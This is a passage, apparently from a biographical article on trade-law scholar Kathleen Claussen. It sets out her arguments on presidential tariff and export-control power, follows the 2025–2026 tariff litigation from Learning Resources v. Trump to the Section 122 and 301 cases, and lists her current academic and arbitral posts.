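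They conclude that the president has no independent power to regulate foreign commerce, even in war. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court agreed that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, but it did not decide whether they have that power in wartime. The historical evidence is thinner for wartime. Madison made his request to Congress, but a president may do that out of prudence even if he believes he could act alone. *Little* is better evidence because the Court ruled against an executive order issued during a conflict.

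### The case for presidential power

Defenders of a presidential role can point to long practice. Presidents have concluded hundreds of trade agreements without a vote in Congress, which has seldom stopped them. In the steel mills case, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that an unbroken executive practice, known to Congress and never questioned, could become part of the president's constitutional power, an idea lawyers call "historical gloss".

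The president also conducts diplomacy, and trade is often part of it. A tariff threat can be a bargaining tool, and other governments need to deal with someone who can speak for the whole United States. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. The Justice Department relied on the president's diplomatic role to conclude that he could withdraw from a trade agreement that Congress had approved. With hundreds of members, Congress may also be too slow and divided to respond to a crisis.

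Claussen and Meyer reply that the practice is too recent to change what the Constitution meant. They found that from 1830 to 1930 presidents regularly acted under statutes and did not claim trade powers of their own. The Senate rejected an 1840s treaty to lower duties on German goods after its foreign relations committee objected that control of trade belonged to Congress. They also argue that Congress cannot have consented to recent deals that the executive never reported to it. Claussen knew from her search for mini-deals that the executive often failed to report them.

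They distinguish speaking for the country in diplomacy from making its law. A president can bargain with another government, but a tariff is a tax that someone in the United States has to pay. They add that Congress had authorized the arms embargo in *Curtiss-Wright*, so the Court did not need its famous phrase to decide the case.

Claussen and Meyer address speed in their 2024 article, observing that Section 232 allows a long investigation, which hardly suggests an emergency. The time limit they propose would still let the president act at once and bring in Congress afterward.

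The answer on speed is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on any theory of the Constitution. The answer on practice will convince only judges who give founding-era evidence more weight than later practice. Even if every court accepted the whole argument, many tariffs would survive, because a president who follows the terms of Section 232 doesn't need an independent power.

### AI and export controls

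The argument applies to exports as well as imports. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of AI and semiconductor technology to China. Claussen and Meyer cite those controls in a footnote as one example of a government using economic security to justify new trade restrictions. Claussen does not appear to have commented publicly on AI chips or models themselves.

Her argument can therefore be applied to chip controls only by inference. It would not make them unlawful, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive broad power to require licenses for sensitive technology. Cremean (2026) argues that regulators should keep considering AI controls under that act, but that the rules must be narrow and weigh competing interests. On Claussen's reasoning, the president could use the powers in the act but could not expand them by citing his role in foreign affairs. Her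 proposed time limit would probably not apply to these controls, because her article proposes it for other statutes.

The proposal on trade agreements would matter more, since it expressly covers exports. If a president promised China access to advanced chips as part of a trade deal, the deal could not be the legal basis for the sales unless Congress had authorized or approved it. The president could still license the sales under the 2018 act. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some members of Congress have raised concerns about Trump negotiating the terms of chip controls with China.

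A January 2026 rule opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In May, however, Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* still described a shifting mix of bans, tariffs and licenses. The day after the rule came out, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and a similar chip. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that the two measures together amounted to a 25 percent fee on exporting the chips to China. Claussen would start by asking which statute allows such a charge. Even Congress might not be able to authorize it openly, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

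The government has since used export controls on AI models too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The embargo treated allies as adversaries, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Claussen's argument would bear on whether Congress had given the department the power to impose the embargo, rather than on whether it was good policy.

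## The tariff cases of 2025 and 2026, and her present posts

In 2025 the courts had to decide whether a president could use IEEPA, an emergency law that does not mention tariffs, to tax imports. That February, President Trump announced IEEPA tariffs on goods from Canada, China and Mexico, citing illegal migration and drug smuggling. On April 2 he announced a 10 percent tariff on goods from every country, with higher rates for many, and named the US trade deficit as the emergency. The average US tariff reached 23 percent that month, about ten times its level a year earlier. Over the summer he added 40 percent on goods from Brazil because it was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and 25 percent on most Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil and gas.

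### From the trade court to the Supreme Court

Small businesses and a group of states sued in the Court of International Trade. Two other companies sued in a federal district court in Washington. Both courts ruled against the tariffs.

The challengers mainly argued that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. In IEEPA the same verb applies to holding, using and transferring property, so on the government's reading a president could also create property and sales taxes. They also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic and political importance. Finally, they doubted that there was an "unusual" threat, because the United States had run a trade deficit every year since 1976.

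The government answered that a tariff does regulate imports, because it changes what people buy. It pointed out that an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariff under an older law with the same wording. It also asked the courts to defer to the president in foreign affairs, the kind of argument Claussen and Meyer had criticized in 2024.

On August 29, 2025, the Federal Circuit ruled against the tariffs by seven votes to four. The majority held that IEEPA did not authorize these tariffs, but did not decide whether it could ever authorize any. Four of the seven would have held that it never could. The four dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

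Claussen, Meyer and the law professor Julian Arato published an essay on the dispute that November, before the Supreme Court had ruled. They called Trump's use of IEEPA an extraordinary claim of power, because the act has none of the checks found in other tariff laws. But they warned that a ruling against him might change little, because he could turn to Sections 122, 232, 301 or 338 and probably reach a similar result. Only Congress could close off those routes, and they thought it unlikely to do so. In April the Senate had voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind one set of tariffs on Canada, but the measure had gone no further.

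The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and the vote was six to three, according to *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026). Roberts wrote that the words "regulate" and "importation" "cannot bear such weight". The Court doubted that Congress would have hidden its power to tax inside an ordinary power to regulate. It also held that such challenges belong only in the Court of International Trade, so the companies that gave the case its name had sued in the wrong court.

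### What Claussen told readers

Claussen explained the ruling within days in *What Just Happened* (2026), a column for the online law and policy journal Just Security. She stressed that the Court had treated the tariffs as a question of taxation rather than foreign affairs. She also read the decision as broader than the Federal Circuit's, because it appeared to rule out all IEEPA tariffs.

She was less sure that the Court would have gone so far in a smaller case. Trump had also threatened "secondary" tariffs on countries that traded with US adversaries, for example by buying Venezuelan oil. She suggested that if he had used IEEPA only for those tariffs, the outcome might have been different, or nobody might have sued.

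Most of the column was about what would happen next. Her main expectations were that:

- the president could rebuild much of the tariff system under other statutes
- importers would challenge the new Section 122 tariff, and the president might try to renew it after 150 days
- courts would probably defer to the executive on questions of economic security
- refunds would be slow and uncertain
- the government would say that its trade deals had survived.

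### Rebuilding the tariffs

Claussen was right that the government could use other statutes to replace most of the tariffs the Court had struck down. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a 10 percent global tariff under Section 122, and the next day he said he would raise it to 15 percent. The tariff took effect on February 24, and the government was still collecting 10 percent in June. The statute's 150-day limit meant that the tariff would end on July 24.

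The administration then turned to Section 301. On July 23 it announced tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on most goods from 60 economies, on the ground that they had not done enough about forced labor. According to the states that later sued, those economies supply 99.4 percent of US imports.

In November USTR (2026) also determined that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened US commerce. According to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), USTR proposed headline tariffs of 20 to 40 percent, with lower caps for partners that had made deals or were still negotiating them. Goods from China would face a 20 percent tariff while its trade truce with Washington held and 40 percent if the truce collapsed, on top of the roughly 25 percent left from Trump's first term.

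She overestimated how quickly the administration could re-create the tariffs. She wrote that the president could restore much of the old system before March, and that on one reading of Section 301 its tariffs could begin within days, because the statute lets USTR act before a hearing when speed is necessary. The forced-labor tariffs came five months after the ruling. The investigation into excess capacity took eight months, and the resulting tariffs will not start until after a hearing on January 25, 2027. For most of the spring and summer, the main replacement was a flat 10 percent tariff.

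The new tariffs do not match the old ones country by country either. The special tariff on Brazil was 40 percent under IEEPA, but the one Trump imposed in July was 25 percent. The Court's decision therefore reduced some tariffs and delayed others, even though the president kept most of his power to impose them.

### Section 122 in court

Claussen forecast a challenge to Section 122, which covers "balance-of-payments deficits". She expected importers to argue that the country had no such deficits. Twenty-four states and two businesses, the toy company Basic Fun! and the spice importer Burlap & Barrel, soon brought cases.

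On May 7 the Court of International Trade ruled two to one, with Judge Timothy Stanceu dissenting, that the tariff was unlawful. According to Orrick's *Court of International Trade Rules that Global 10% Tariff Is Invalid* (2026), the majority found that Trump's proclamation relied on the wrong deficits. A country has a trade deficit when it buys more from abroad than it sells. The balance of payments also counts investment and other flows of money, so foreign investment can offset a trade deficit.

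The government had some reason to expect a better result, because the same court had seemed to suggest in the IEEPA case that Section 122 was the more suitable law for dealing with deficits. Claussen had warned that this was probably a side remark that would not bind another judge.

The victory was narrow, because the court blocked collection only from the two businesses and the state of Washington. It held that the other states had not shown they were importers who had paid or could have paid the tariff. Washington had paid it through its public university, according to Insurance Journal's *Trade Court Rules Trump Tariffs Illegal, but Issues Narrow Block* (2026).

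Nobody has tested whether a president can renew the tariff. Under the statute, only Congress can extend it beyond 150 days, but Claussen pointed out that a president might declare the problem again on day 151 and start a new period. Trump moved to Section 301 instead, and the forced-labor tariffs took effect on the day the Section 122 tariff was due to expire.

### Whether the courts defer

Claussen expected the next cases to be harder for importers than the IEEPA case, which was about what a word meant. Under the other statutes, importers would often have to dispute the executive's judgment, for instance that car imports threaten national security. She wrote that courts were likely to avoid such questions or accept the government's answer.

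The record so far is mixed. The trade court's May ruling counts against her, because she had used the balance-of-payments question as one of her examples. However, the majority interpreted the phrase in the statute and found that the deficits in the proclamation fell outside it, without rejecting the government's economic data. A court reluctant to second-guess a president on the economy may still read a statute strictly.

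So far, the Federal Circuit has ruled more as she predicted. On June 11 it let the government keep collecting the tariff during the appeal, making a preliminary finding that the government was "likely to succeed on the merits", according to Newsday's *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that the businesses have since urged the court to preserve their victory. The appeal appears to have been undecided in early December. The case still matters after the tariff's expiry because other importers may be able to claim refunds if the May ruling stands.

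The forced-labor tariffs will be a better test. Burlap & Barrel and another small business sued on July 24, the day after the announcement, according to The Korea Times' *2 US businesses sue Trump gov't over new Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Twenty-five states sued on August 3. They allege that USTR rushed its investigations, skipped required consultations with individual countries and never explained why economies with very different policies should face nearly the same rate. Ma (2026), in *25 US states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs*, quotes their claim of "no rational fit" between forced labor and blanket global tariffs.

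Claussen had described how a challenger can win on procedure without removing the tariffs. When importers challenged the first-term tariffs on China, the trade court agreed that USTR had not dealt properly with public comments. But it gave the agency another chance to answer them, the agency did so, and the tariffs survived. The states' challenge could end the same way.

Others see more risk for the government. Kennedy and Reade (2026) argue in *Section 301 Tariffs and China* that the new tariffs face legal hurdles and have not achieved their economic aims. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the November proposals would hurt efforts to reduce excess capacity. By Claussen's account, a court would probably leave an objection like Gundermann's to the executive. The trade court had not decided the forced-labor cases by October, and a group of small businesses was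 still arguing then that USTR's underlying report did not meet the statute's requirements.

Trump had also used IEEPA to end the exemption that let packages worth less than $800 enter without duty, and he kept the exemption suspended after the ruling. Claussen asked what authority he still had to do this, but left the question open. In August the trade court held that IEEPA did allow the suspension, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. For now, a president can therefore use the act to remove a tariff exemption even though he cannot use it to create a tariff.

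### Refunds

Claussen was partly wrong about refunds. She wrote that US Customs and Border Protection could refund importers without requiring them to go to court, but that this seemed unlikely given the administration's attitude. The agency did build a system for this, called CAPE. By August it had paid back more than $115 billion of the $166 billion at stake, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion*.

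Her doubts about the rest were justified. In March Judge Richard Eaton, who hears all the refund cases at the trade court, ruled that every importer who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund, and issued an order to that effect in April. The government has appealed and wants to limit refunds to importers who sued. It argues that Supreme Court precedent bars the trade court from ordering refunds for everyone, as Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports.

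Thousands of importers are still waiting. Some had technical trouble with the system or lacked the right paperwork. Others had imported through another company that was legally the importer, a problem Claussen had foreseen when she mentioned carriers such as UPS and FedEx. On October 8 the trade court let a class action proceed for importers who had not brought their own cases. In November the class's lawyers asked for an order covering more than 330,000 importers, and the government has until December 9 to respond.

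### The trade deals and a product from Japan

Several governments negotiated lower rates while the IEEPA tariffs were in force. Claussen predicted that the administration would say these deals had survived the ruling, and it did. Trump revoked several of his tariff orders on the day of the ruling, but not the orders that put the deals into effect.

She used a product from Japan to show the resulting confusion. At 9:59 on the morning of the ruling, an importer could look up the rate and find that it was probably the 15 percent Japan had negotiated. Two minutes later nobody knew the rate, and lawyers disagreed about whether the negotiated rate still applied or the new global tariff would replace it.

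Suppose the shipment is worth $100,000 and the product's ordinary duty, which predates Trump's tariffs, is 3 percent. The negotiated 15 percent rate included the ordinary duty, but the Section 122 tariff was added to the ordinary duty.

| Rule applied | Total rate | Duty owed |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rate | 15% | $15,000 |
| Section 122 tariff at 10% | 13% | $13,000 |
| Section 122 tariff at the 15% Trump announced | 18% | $18,000 |
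| USTR's November 2026 proposal | 15% | $15,000 |

At the 10 percent rate, this importer would have saved $2,000 if the deal no longer applied. Importers would also have saved on other products with an ordinary duty below 5 percent, but would have paid more on products with a duty above that. Customs stopped collecting IEEPA tariffs on February 24 and the government then collected 10 percent worldwide, so the importer probably paid $13,000. Claussen observed that an importer who still had to pay the higher negotiated rate could sue. If the global rate had gone up to 15 percent, the deal would have protected the importer, which helps explain why the European Union objected to the increase.

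She expected the government to defend the negotiated rates with arguments she considered weak. It might say, for example, that IEEPA allowed the president to make the deals and that the deals then set the rates. By November the administration had a stronger legal basis. USTR proposed Section 301 tariffs capped at 15 percent for Japan, including ordinary duties. For South Korea, the new tariff would add as much as 2.5 percentage points to the 12.5 percent forced-labor tariff, reaching the agreed 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026).

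The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said he was "sticking to" the agreed rates because the deals help to solve the problem of excess capacity. Challengers may find that explanation useful. Vietnam's tariff rate would be 20 percent with a deal and 35 percent without one, which could suggest that the rate depends more on the negotiations than on the harm USTR says it found. No court has yet ruled on this question.

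### Present posts

Claussen remains a professor at Georgetown. According to Georgetown Law, she has been managing faculty co-director of its Institute of International Economic Law since 2024 and is responsible for the institute's programs, budget and administration. She spent part of the summer of 2026 as a visiting fellow at Campion Hall, Oxford. For the 2026–2027 academic year she is a Crane Fellow in Law and Public Policy at Princeton, where she continues as principal investigator of the Economic Agreements Research Network. She also co-founded SAILS, a consortium for the study of international law scholarship.

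She was co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of International Economic Law* from 2021 to 2026, although her biography at Just Security still lists the post. She sits on the editorial boards of Just Security and the *American Journal of International Law*, and on the governing bodies of the American Society of International Law. She is an adviser on the American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, a reference work that courts often consult.

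Claussen continues to work in dispute settlement and has served as arbitrator, counsel or counsel to the tribunal in more than a dozen trade and investment cases. She is on several governments' rosters of arbitrators. The White House named her one of four US members of the panel of conciliators at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes. Conciliators help a government and an investor reach a settlement but, unlike arbitrators, cannot impose one.
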